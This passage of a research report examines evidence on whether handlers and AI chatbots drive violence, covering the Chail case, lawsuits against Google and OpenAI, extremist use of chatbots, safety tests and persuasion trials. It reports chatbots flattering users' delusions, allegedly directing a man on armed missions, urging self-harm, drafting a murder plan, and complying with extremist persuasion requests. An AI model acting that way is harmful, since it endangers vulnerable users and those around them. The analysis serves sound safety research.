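None of these percentages is a rate per person approached. In the notation used earlier, the share of acts that depended on the handler is $1 - p_0/p_1$, which depends only on the ratio of a target's chance of acting without a handler ($p_0$) to the chance with one ($p_1$). Suppose that 70% of the 317 cases, or 222, would not have existed without the informant. If informants had approached 1,000 people, they would have created a case for 22% of them. If they had approached a million, they would have done so for 0.02%, but the share of cases that depended on the informant would still be 70%. A handler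 can therefore be necessary for nearly every plot even if he fails with nearly everyone he approaches. Even a rate per person approached would not be a rate of violence, because the police supplied much of what the targets needed.

### People who already voice violent intent

A handler probably has the greatest effect on people who already talk about hurting someone, but the data here only bound that effect. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 3% of people convicted of threats to kill committed homicide within ten years, which can serve as a rough value for $p_0$, the rate without a handler. With no further assumptions, $p_1$, the rate with a handler, could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the handler's effect lies between 3 fewer and 97 more killers per 100 people.

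The negative end could apply to a handler who keeps someone talking until the police step in. For a handler who wants violence, we can reasonably assume the effect is not negative, but the upper limit is still useless. A $p_0$ of 3% may also be wrong for political violence, since courts had convicted these people of threats of any kind. The arrests on minor charges that Mueller and Stewart describe suggest a lower figure, though only for people who know the authorities are watching them.

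To get more than bounds, we have to borrow an effect from somewhere else. One option is to assume that everyone has some underlying tendency to act, that this tendency follows a bell curve, and that only people above a high threshold commit violence. Suppose a handler raises everyone's tendency by the amounts in the reviews of intention experiments, from 0.15 to 0.41 standard deviations. The results for three starting risks are:

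| Risk without a handler | Risk with a handler | Acts added per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 to 6 in 100,000 | 1 to 5 |
| 1% | 1.5% to 2.8% | 500 to 1,800 |
| 3% | 4.2% to 7.1% | 1,200 to 4,100 |

The handler multiplies the risk most for people who were very unlikely to act, by up to about six times, but nearly all of them stay below the threshold for acting. Among people whose risk starts at 3%, the same handler adds roughly a thousand times more acts per person approached. A handler who can find people already voicing violent intent would therefore do far more harm than an equally persuasive one who contacts people at random.

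This is an illustration rather than an estimate, and its weakest assumption is that killing responds to pressure the way exercise or diet does. A handler who works on someone for months could have a much larger effect than a health intervention, but fear, police attention or the lack of a weapon could reduce the effect to almost nothing. Small changes in the shape of the bell curve also affect the result, because so few people are near the threshold.

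The experiments also don't measure the effect of a handler providing an opportunity. McCauley and Moskalenko describe Humam al-Balawi, who had written violent posts online for months without acting on them. Then Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, and he later blew himself up at a CIA base in Afghanistan. They conclude that means and opportunity may be a better explanation than motives for why so few people with radical opinions act. If so, a handler who can only send messages would have less effect than these figures suggest, except on people who already have what they need for a simple attack.

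### The number that would help most

Knowing how many people handlers asked to act, including those who refused, would narrow the estimates most. In the Russian case, that number could be anywhere from about a hundred to several hundred thousand, so the success rate is uncertain by a factor of several thousand. Uncertainty about the number of victims changes the result by a factor of about twenty, and better counts of the attacks would change it by perhaps a factor of two.

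For stings, the equivalent is the number of people whom informants encouraged to commit a crime and then left alone because they refused. The FBI may be able to work out part of this number from its closed investigations. Even a partial count would show whether several hundred prosecutions came from a thousand attempts or a million.

The Russian number may be the easiest to get. The Bank of Russia surveys the public about fraud every year, so it could ask people who lost money whether the caller also told them to set fire to something.

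## AI companions in violent incidents

Relatives, prosecutors and reporters have blamed chatbots for a growing number of violent incidents, but they mean different things by this. A chatbot may have proposed violence, encouraged someone already planning it, answered a practical question, or only received a message about what someone intended to do. For each incident, we need to know what the person wanted before the conversations began, what the chatbot said, what it supplied and what happened next. A judge has made findings on all four points only in the oldest of the cases below.

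### Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, one of them under the Treason Act. The judge heard six days of psychiatric evidence, and *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) reconstructs the year leading up to the incident.

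Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians. He also came to see himself as a Sith, one of the villains in Star Wars. That spring he applied to the Ministry of Defence Police and several military units, in some cases to get closer to the royal family. In September he searched online for "Sandringham Christmas", after the estate where the Queen usually spent the holiday. He looked for a firearm on the dark web, then bought the crossbow on 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions.

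Chail bought the weapon 23 days before he created the companion, so accounts in which the chatbot gave him the idea are wrong. In his journal, he dated the idea to his school years, but he may have rewritten parts of the journal. Hilliard relied more on the job applications, and found that Chail had the idea of killing the Queen before he became mentally ill.

Chail called the companion Sarai and told it on 5 December that he was an assassin. On 11 December he said that he would probably die achieving his purpose. Sarai replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. Two days later it said it did not think he was mad or delusional. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that this would be all right. On Christmas Eve he said he would die the next day. Sarai said it would never let that happen, but agreed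 that they would be united in death.

Sarai's replies look more like those of an affectionate system that agrees with whatever the user has just said than those of a handler with a consistent aim. Sarai told Chail to live, which a handler who wanted the Queen dead would not have done, but also approved an earlier date, which would make no sense for a handler trying to stop him. Sarai also gave him almost no practical help. The closest example comes from Chail's journal, which says Sarai had told him his target would be at a castle.

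Chail told police in February 2022 that he had been hiding in "the perfect position" when he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live. He decided that he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why he gave up. Some doubt remains, because Chail told a nurse on the day of his arrest that his purpose was to kill the Queen, repeated this to doctors the next day, and gave the other explanation only two months later. But he did give himself up with the crossbow ready to fire, and nobody has offered a better explanation.

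The three psychiatrists disagreed about how ill Chail was. Professor Blackwood, instructed by the prosecution, thought he was not psychotic. He saw Chail as a lonely, angry young man who was looking for purpose and notoriety and knew he was talking to software. Dr Brown and Dr Hafferty, who had both treated Chail at Broadmoor, a high-security hospital, thought he had been psychotic. Hafferty considered his judgement critically impaired, while Brown thought he kept some ability to make rational choices. Hilliard found that Chail was psychotic by Christmas Day, and possibly from September, but still bore significant responsibility, and sentenced him to nine years in custody, starting in hospital, with a further five years on licence.

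Blackwood's and Brown's views on the chatbot's influence were much closer. Blackwood thought its supportive replies may have reinforced Chail's intentions, and Brown thought Chail's loneliness and depression made him particularly vulnerable to its encouragement. Chail told Brown that being united with Sarai after death was "quite a big motivating factor". He counted Sarai among several "angels" he had experienced since childhood, and said they had encouraged him but never told him to kill the Queen.

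By 2 December Chail had a target, a weapon and probably a date, so even without his AI companion, Sarai, he was far more likely to attack than almost anyone else. Sarai may have made an attack even more likely by making death seem less of a loss. Abu-Rayyan argued against an attack because he wanted a life with Jannah, whereas Chail expected to meet Sarai after he died. But if Chail's account of his surrender is true, Sarai also stopped him at the last moment. Overall, Sarai could have either raised or lowered the risk to the Queen.

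### The Gavalas lawsuit

The case against Google is closer to an example of a chatbot creating a violent plan, but its claims are still allegations. According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, Joel Gavalas sued the company in federal court in California on 4 March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. CBS News describes it as the first wrongful death suit of its kind against Google, although OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, already faced several.

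Jonathan Gavalas started using Google's chatbot Gemini on 12 August 2025, much as millions of other people had, according to Insurance Business' *Google sued over killer AI claims*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, told O'Brien that Gavalas was going through a divorce and wanted comfort and someone to talk to about video games (*Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*, 2026).

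His father alleges that, after an upgrade that month, the chatbot began calling itself "Xia", claimed to be conscious and addressed Jonathan as its husband and king. ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt* reports that Gemini also allegedly convinced Jonathan that he had to lead a war to free it from captivity, that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was working for a foreign intelligence service.

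Gemini allegedly began sending him on armed "missions" near Miami International Airport on 29 September, just under seven weeks after he started using it. He went there with knives and tactical gear to find a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. Its instructions allegedly included staging a "catastrophic accident" and leaving no witnesses. The truck never appeared, and he attacked nobody. His father alleges that Gemini then encouraged him to end his life. He died by suicide on 2 October.

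Google said that it designed Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. It added that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline, but that "unfortunately AI models are not perfect". According to the complaint, his account triggered 38 flags for sensitive queries about self-harm or violence. Edelson told O'Brien it was unclear whether any human reviewer had seen the most alarming conversations. By April 2026 no court had tested the allegations, Google had filed neither an answer nor a motion, and the court had scheduled a first case conference for 2 June.

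Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that Gavalas had thought about violence before August 2025. If he had not, and if the chatbot proposed the missions, his case would be stronger evidence of a handler-like effect than anything in the Chail case. Both conditions are uncertain. The public has seen the messages that his family's lawyers chose to quote, and a user who enjoys science fiction can contribute a lot to a shared story before the chatbot's replies become alarming. The complete logs would show whether he or the chatbot first mentioned the airport.

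The missions resemble the Russian telephone frauds more than radicalisation. Gavalas supposedly believed in a robot, a truck and a federal investigation that did not exist, and he might have gone home at once if he had learned the truth. But the Russian callers were lying on purpose, and nobody claims that anyone at Google wanted him to attack an airport.

It is also unclear how close he came to hurting anyone. O'Brien's headline says he "resisted" the call for a mass-casualty event, but according to the allegations in the article, he went to the scene and the truck never arrived. Travelling there with knives counts as preparation, but there is no evidence of whether he would have attacked a truck or let it pass.

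### Other claims of encouragement

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT reportedly linked to first murder* credits The Wall Street Journal with first reporting his repeated conversations with ChatGPT. The incident monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, says in *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) that the chatbot affirmed and amplified his paranoid beliefs. Adams's heirs are suing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. O'Brien reports that they allege ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother, which is different from alleging that it told him to kill her.

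James Gates, a North Carolina man, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 5 November 2026. He had survived an alleged poisoning the year before, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises his claim that ChatGPT fed his wife's delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing in a divorce, then wrote her a "personalized plan" to kill him and escape punishment. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*.

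If Gates is right, the chatbot provided both encouragement and material help, so it is harder to tell which mattered. Someone who asks for a murder plan has usually decided something already, so the messages from before she asked would be the most informative.

| Person | Intent before the chatbot | What the chatbot said | What it supplied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | A plan to kill the Queen, and a crossbow | Affection and reassurance, but also that his purpose was to live | Possibly a guess about where the Queen would be | Entered the castle grounds and surrendered |
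| Gavalas (alleged) | None reported | That he had to free it from captivity | "Missions" near an airport | Went there armed, attacked nobody, later died by suicide |
| Soelberg (alleged) | Unknown | That his paranoid beliefs were right | Nothing reported | Killed his mother and himself |
| Gates's wife (alleged) | Unknown | That her husband was mistreating her | A plan to kill him | He survived an alleged poisoning |

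In the three allegations, the chatbot mainly changed or strengthened what someone believed about the facts, and did little, if anything, to argue that violence is right. Somebody who believes a relative is plotting against them may turn violent without any change in values. A chatbot could cause this more easily than political radicalisation, because it only has to agree with a suspicion the user already has. But some people with paranoid beliefs become violent without using a chatbot.

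Cause and effect are particularly hard to separate in a killing in Maine in February 2025. *Deaths linked to chatbots*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that a man killed his wife and attacked his mother. A state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed that his wife had become part machine. The chatbot might have produced or fed that belief, but he might equally have used it so much because he was already losing touch with reality. His hours of use don't show which explanation is right. The chatbot's messages to him would be much more informative.

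### Information and planning help

In several other cases, people blame a chatbot for answering questions. A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after reading chat logs linked to the suspect. The suspect was awaiting trial in April 2026. Victims' families allege that he discussed mass shootings, firearms, campus activity and media attention with ChatGPT, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). Uthmeier said that if ChatGPT were a person, it would face murder charges. The Decoder's *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT coached FSU shooter on gun operation* reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot had only given information anyone could find online and had not promoted anything illegal.

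OpenAI's defence depends on what the suspect would have done without ChatGPT. If he would have found the same facts with a search engine in a few minutes, the chatbot made little difference to the attack, even if its answers look bad in court. The defence is weaker where a chatbot did something a search engine can't, such as improving a plan over many sessions. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, describes a 16-year-old in Finland who spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and a plan. He then stabbed three female classmates in May 2025. The chatbot may well have improved his plan, although a boy who works on a manifesto for months is already highly motivated.

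ASIS International also mentions the man behind a vehicle explosion in Las Vegas in January 2025, who had asked ChatGPT about explosives and about evading the police. doc.surf's *Deaths linked to chatbots* lists an 18-year-old in Wales who questioned DeepSeek's chatbot before murdering his mother in October 2025. It also lists a woman in Seoul whom prosecutors charged after two men died of overdoses in early 2026. Police say she had asked ChatGPT whether combining alcohol and drugs could kill. None of these reports describes a chatbot suggesting violence or urging anyone to go through with it. The questions suggest that the people asking them already had violence in mind, so we can learn little about persuasion from these cases.

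### A chatbot company that knew

In June 2025 OpenAI's abuse detection flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for "furtherance of violent activities", and the company banned it. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and, in February 2026, killed eight people in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT under scrutiny as Florida investigates campus shooting* (2026) describes a lawsuit by the family of a 12-year-old victim. The family says twelve OpenAI employees had flagged Van Rootselaar's posts as showing an imminent risk and had considered going to the police. OpenAI has said that it considered alerting the police but that the case did not meet its threshold at the time.

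The main complaint in this case is that people at the company knew and did nothing further, which could be true even if the chatbot did not make Van Rootselaar more violent. Unlike confiding in a handler for an armed group, which gives nothing away to the authorities, confiding in a commercial chatbot may leave a record that the company can read. Chatbots could therefore prevent some attacks even if they encourage others.

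The number of attacks companies could prevent depends on how well they can tell serious plans from talk. Warren and colleagues followed people convicted of making threats and found that few went on to kill anyone. The share is presumably even lower among people who type violent messages to a chatbot. A company that reported all these users would send the police mostly false alarms, but it would miss people like Van Rootselaar if it waited for firm evidence.

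### Use by extremists

The widest review of extremist plots is ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* (2026). It was prompted partly by the late August arrest of a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack, who police say may have used AI to plan it. ICCT has identified at least eleven extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months. The review analyses twelve plots in detail and looks mainly at how chatbots helped with preparation, so it documents material help much better than encouragement.

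Armed groups use chatbots in a similar way. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, studied Boko Haram and its rival, Islamic State West Africa Province. She conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to the newsletter post *The handler was the app*, by dexteringram. ICCT reports that fighters used chatbots to improve explosives and tactics, and that jihadi groups train their regional affiliates to use AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* quotes Juelich as saying that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional", despite members' enthusiasm for it. The interviews are good evidence that chatbots can assist violent people, but because these men had joined an armed group before they used a chatbot, the interviews provide almost no evidence that chatbots make people violent.

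McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that the cell behind the November 2025 explosion near the Red Fort in New Delhi was aligned with al-Qaeda and had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT. He cites Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors extremists' use of technology. The organisation has also tested 27 models with terrorism-related requests, and ICCT reports that about a third gave answers that could help an attacker. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, however, reports that three in five models failed the organisation's safety test. These tests don't measure whether such answers lead to more attacks.

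Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws for the government, has warned that chatbots could also radicalise people. GNET examined how much evidence supports this warning, because it might shape policy. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects AI to make recruitment, propaganda and planning easier, but not to transform terrorism overnight. Both concerns are reasonable, but the documented plots mostly involve people who already wanted help.

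### Why the cases give no rate

Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that people have accused ChatGPT of abetting in less than two years. Gates is alive, so the count includes at least one case that isn't a homicide, and even an exact count wouldn't give a rate without a denominator.

We should expect the list of killers who used ChatGPT to grow even if ChatGPT is harmless, because more people now use chatbots. OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* estimates from web traffic that, across the countries it covers, the average share of the population using them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% in January 2026. If chatbots had no effect on violence and killers were as likely to use them as everyone else, about 180 of every 1,000 killers would have been users at the start of that year and 280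 at the end, an increase of 56%. Police and journalists have also learned to look for chat logs, which would increase the number of reported cases further.

Lawsuits are selective in other ways. They require a serious injury or death, a family willing to sue, surviving messages and a company with money. Lawyers then choose which clients to take and which messages to quote. Edelson represents the families in the Gavalas and Adams cases and the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. If the complaints look alike, that may be partly because the same lawyer looks for the same features, such as deep attachment and escalating delusions. Incident databases such as the OECD's monitor, which collects cases automatically from news reports, don't correct for this.

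People whom a chatbot calmed down are almost entirely missing from the evidence. They have no injury to sue over, and the press has no incident to report. We know that Sarai's words may have helped stop Chail only because he had already got into the castle grounds and had to explain himself to the police. If he had changed his mind at home in Southampton, there would probably be no record of it.

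AI companies could fill some of these gaps. OpenAI knows how many accounts it has banned for the same reason as Van Rootselaar's, and police could check how many of the account holders later committed violence. That would show how often people who reveal violent plans to a chatbot go on to commit violence, but not how the chatbot affected them. To estimate that, researchers would need similar users who got different replies. Companies create that comparison whenever they replace a model, as OpenAI did when it retired GPT-4o, the model that Gates blames. Attacks may be too rare for this comparison to work, but changes in how users talk about hurting someone would be easier to detect.

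## Measured persuasion and attachment in AI systems

Randomized experiments can show what difference a chatbot made, which lawsuits and court files cannot, but only for harmless outcomes. Researchers have measured whether AI changes people's opinions, whether it changes their behavior, and whether people become attached to it. Others have tested, mostly with simulated users, how chatbots respond to a user's grievance. Results on one of these questions poorly predict results on the others.

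### Opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments on 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

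| Persuader | Average shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| AI (first two experiments) | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among participants who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

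The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, as the earlier *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) also found. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

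That last result matters for the lawsuits, several of which allege that a chatbot strengthened false beliefs about a relative or a plot. In other respects, the experiments differ greatly from what handlers do. Cromitie, McDavid and Nuttall wanted money, affection, company or practical help, and a persuader with more facts would probably not have influenced them more.

Most of the effect also wore off. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A companion that someone talks to every day could renew the effect, but the experiments did not test repeated persuasion on the same subject. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the experiments cannot show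 how persuasive a trusted human or AI friend would be.

### Actions

In a separate study by much of the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models talked to 14,779 British adults for about seven minutes and tried to persuade them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than among people who had a neutral conversation in the first experiment, and 19.7 points higher in the second.

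This directly measures $p_1 - p_0$ in the earlier notation, the difference a persuader makes to the chance that someone acts. The count includes everyone who refused, and people were assigned to the persuader at random. The evidence on stings, frauds and remote recruiters has neither feature. But the act measured here was signing a petition, which takes a minute and carries almost no risk.

The first experiment also included other actions. Participants were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with the petition's sponsor rather than switch it to another charity. They gave the sponsor an extra 4.9% of a bonus they had earned. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of 100, in a dull task that raised money for it, but this result was not statistically significant without the petition on child poverty. The effect therefore looked smaller when the action required money or effort.

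The donation experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues shows that persuasion can have a large effect even when acting on it costs people a little money. An AI or one of 18 professional canvassers asked participants to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. The AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the canvassers raised it by about 7p. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again, and neither effect was detectable.

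The types of conversation that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first petition experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Both correlations compare only a few averages, and the strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected. But supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions and the worst of the eight for getting signatures. This fits the gap between intention and behaviour found in other research, and it means that an AI's ability to get people to act can't be inferred from its ability to change their opinions.

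Opinions moved mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. If that pattern held for violence, an AI persona would do more to move people who already approve of violence to act than to win over people who don't. The comparison was exploratory, though, and an attack would conflict with the rest of a supporter's life in a way that signing a petition doesn't.

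Participants in all these experiments were paid to have the conversation. People outside a study can close the window, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to AI persuasion. This obstacle mostly doesn't apply to AI companions, because their users come back by choice.

### Attachment over four weeks

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what makes people want to return to an AI. They adjusted the internal workings of one AI model to make five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and expressed interest in a relationship. The researchers assigned each of 2,028 British adults one version to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters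 or politics.

People who used the warm versions felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and 10 points better understood. They became more attached to a moderately warm version than to the warmest one. Typical models released in 2025 were already almost as warm as the moderate version.

Reliance, which includes acting on the AI's advice, is the most relevant measure for comparing the AI with a handler. The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the AI's warmth did. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by nearly 9 points, while warmth raised it by less than 3. Letting the AI remember earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes.

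Enjoyment and attachment moved in opposite directions. At the start, participants found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to 4 points, while sadness at parting had increased. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency because these participants came to like the AI less but want it more.

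That figure includes people who had talked to a cold version, so not all of it can be attributed to warmth. Warmth added about one person with this pattern for every 23 exposed to it, which implies roughly 25% with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. Combining warmth with personal conversations added one for every 11. The pattern is much milder than clinical addiction. Some of the sadness appeared only in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and a month of warm conversations had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

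At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds were twice as high as among people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. Warm versions did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones overall.

OpenAI's trial with MIT also lasted four weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that 981 participants sent more than 300,000 messages, using text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), states that participants received $100 for completing the study. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to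 heavy use instead of the other way round.

Fang found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent, while those who generally form strong emotional attachments tended to be lonelier. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes this trust, along with a liking for the chatbot as company, as something participants already had at the start. A handler who looked for trusting people would presumably find the people most likely to become dependent.

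The two trials differ on whether personal conversations increase dependence. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people assigned personal topics were, if anything, less emotionally dependent than people who could talk about anything. Kirk and colleagues instead compared personal topics with politics and asked about reliance, so both results could be right. The evidence is too limited to conclude that confiding in a chatbot makes most people dependent on it.

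Neither trial could reveal much about rare reactions. Gavalas allegedly went on his first armed mission less than seven weeks after he began using Gemini, so a four-week trial is not obviously too short. But if one user in 10,000 reacted like that, a trial of 2,000 people would probably include no such users.

### Attachment over a year

Longer studies have followed people without controlling which chatbot they used or how. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. The most intensive users at the start were the most likely to have continued, and they also confided in chatbots more and used them more for companionship.

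Continued heavy chatbot use was weakly associated with less time spent with other people and lower wellbeing. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not rule out that some users turned to a chatbot after, for example, their friends moved away. The 63% who did not answer the second survey may also have had different experiences.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) points out that the strongest studies suggesting that AI companions harm social life, a four-week trial and a twelve-month panel, had no comparison group without AI. We therefore don't know how much of users' isolation would have developed anyway. Isolation matters here because it removes the friends and relatives who might talk someone out of an attack.

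In a smaller study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) questioned 114 adults a year after they had taken part in a five-week experiment. Some had used an AI every day during the experiment to talk about stress and personal struggles. They became more attached to it, but neither they nor the comparison group reported more dependence by the end of the five weeks.

A year later, people who started with stronger reasons of any kind for using AI reported more trouble controlling their use. Using it to manage feelings explained more of this link than how often they used it. Loneliness, impulsiveness and mental health at the start did not reliably predict later trouble, although a sample of 114 could easily miss a modest effect. Suh and colleagues measured problematic use only at the end, so some participants may already have had the problem at the start.

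### Replies to people with a grievance

None of these attachment studies involved a chatbot that pushed users toward any goal, let alone violence. The Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, has built a test called Elevate of how chatbots handle conversations that could lead to violence.

*Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, by Windeler and Rice, describes how researchers test chatbots in such conversations. They write opening messages like those a vulnerable person might send, and a simulated user continues the conversation over several turns. Specialists, including people who help others leave extremist movements, check that the scenarios are realistic. Human and AI judges score the chatbot's replies, with the experts' scores as the standard.

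In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice about the test, which the foundation ran on 11 chatbots. In some scenarios the user mainly wants information, and the chatbot has to recognise when to refuse or answer only in part. In others the user expresses a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more extreme. The grievance scenarios come closest to a handler's encouragement.

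A chatbot fails a conversation when most of the judges think it should. Rice told Jankowicz that the judges disagreed about how much risk to accept, since many people who complain angrily to a chatbot are not on a path to violence. A stricter panel would fail more of the same replies, so differences between chatbots are more informative than any one chatbot's failure rate. Because the users are simulated, even a clear failure shows only what the chatbot wrote, not whether a real person would have hurt someone after reading it.

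ISD's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) applied a related approach to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants, in both general chatbots and companions. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* describes two of the conversations. Arya, a chatbot from Gab.ai, told a user worried about crime by migrants to buy guns and suggested forming a "patrol group" that sounded armed. Nomi, a companion, gave way over ten exchanges until it said it would no longer defend feminism. Arya introduced the weapons, whereas Nomi mostly yielded to the user, much as Sarai did with Chail. These two examples cannot show how often either behaviour occurs.

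Many other tests measure practical help. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports on an investigation that CNN and the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published in March 2026. Investigators posed as 13-year-olds planning attacks and collected more than 700 replies from ten chatbots. Eight of the ten helped. Encouragement was much rarer. The report highlights seven cases, all from Character.AI, in which the chatbot urged violence without prompting. That is about one in a hundred of all replies, and about one in ten of Character.AI's if the investigators divided their questions evenly among the chatbots.

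The Tech Against Terrorism test that three in five models failed covered more than 130 systems, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). By July, Tech Against Terrorism (2026) had also counted more than 30 public cases in which AI served as what it calls an operational assistant. Both figures concern material help, so they don't measure how often chatbots encourage people who haven't asked for help.

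A chatbot might also encourage violence because somebody instructed it to. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied with the most extreme requests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly all requests, and the researchers did not have to bypass its safeguards.

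The result dates from February 2026 and may not hold for later Gemini models. But a handler who wants to run a persona needs only one model that complies, so refusals by the others offer limited protection. Kowal and colleagues measured whether the models would attempt persuasion, and the trials of ordinary persuasion suggest that some attempts would change opinions. It is unknown whether they would change anyone's readiness to commit violence.

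### What harmless experiments could measure

No study combines a long attachment, deliberate pressure and violent behaviour. The chatbots in the attachment trials made no requests of users, participants in the persuasion trials had no prior relationship with the persuader, and most tests about violence involved no real users. An experiment with all three would be unethical, but researchers can study attachment and pressure together if the requested action is harmless.

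The simplest version would extend the trial by Kirk and colleagues. After four weeks with a companion, every participant would receive the same appeal to sign a petition, half from the companion and half from a chatbot they had never used. Any difference in signing rates would show how much the relationship adds to the argument. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% would take about 3,200 people, 1,600 in each group, which is feasible for a team that has already recruited 2,028.

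If the companion did no better, attachment might still matter for harder requests, because people don't need a friend's encouragement to sign a petition. A second experiment could ask participants to do something they would rather not do, such as give part of their pay to the charity they had ranked last or continue with a dull task like the file-renaming in the robot experiment. Researchers would record every refusal and whether asking again changed the answer.

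The same design could test whether remote recruiters' small tasks make people more willing or only filter out the unwilling. Half of the participants would get a series of growing requests, and the other half would get only the final one. If the small requests make people more willing, a larger share of the first group, including those who quit early, would agree to the final request. If they only filter, the shares would be about equal.

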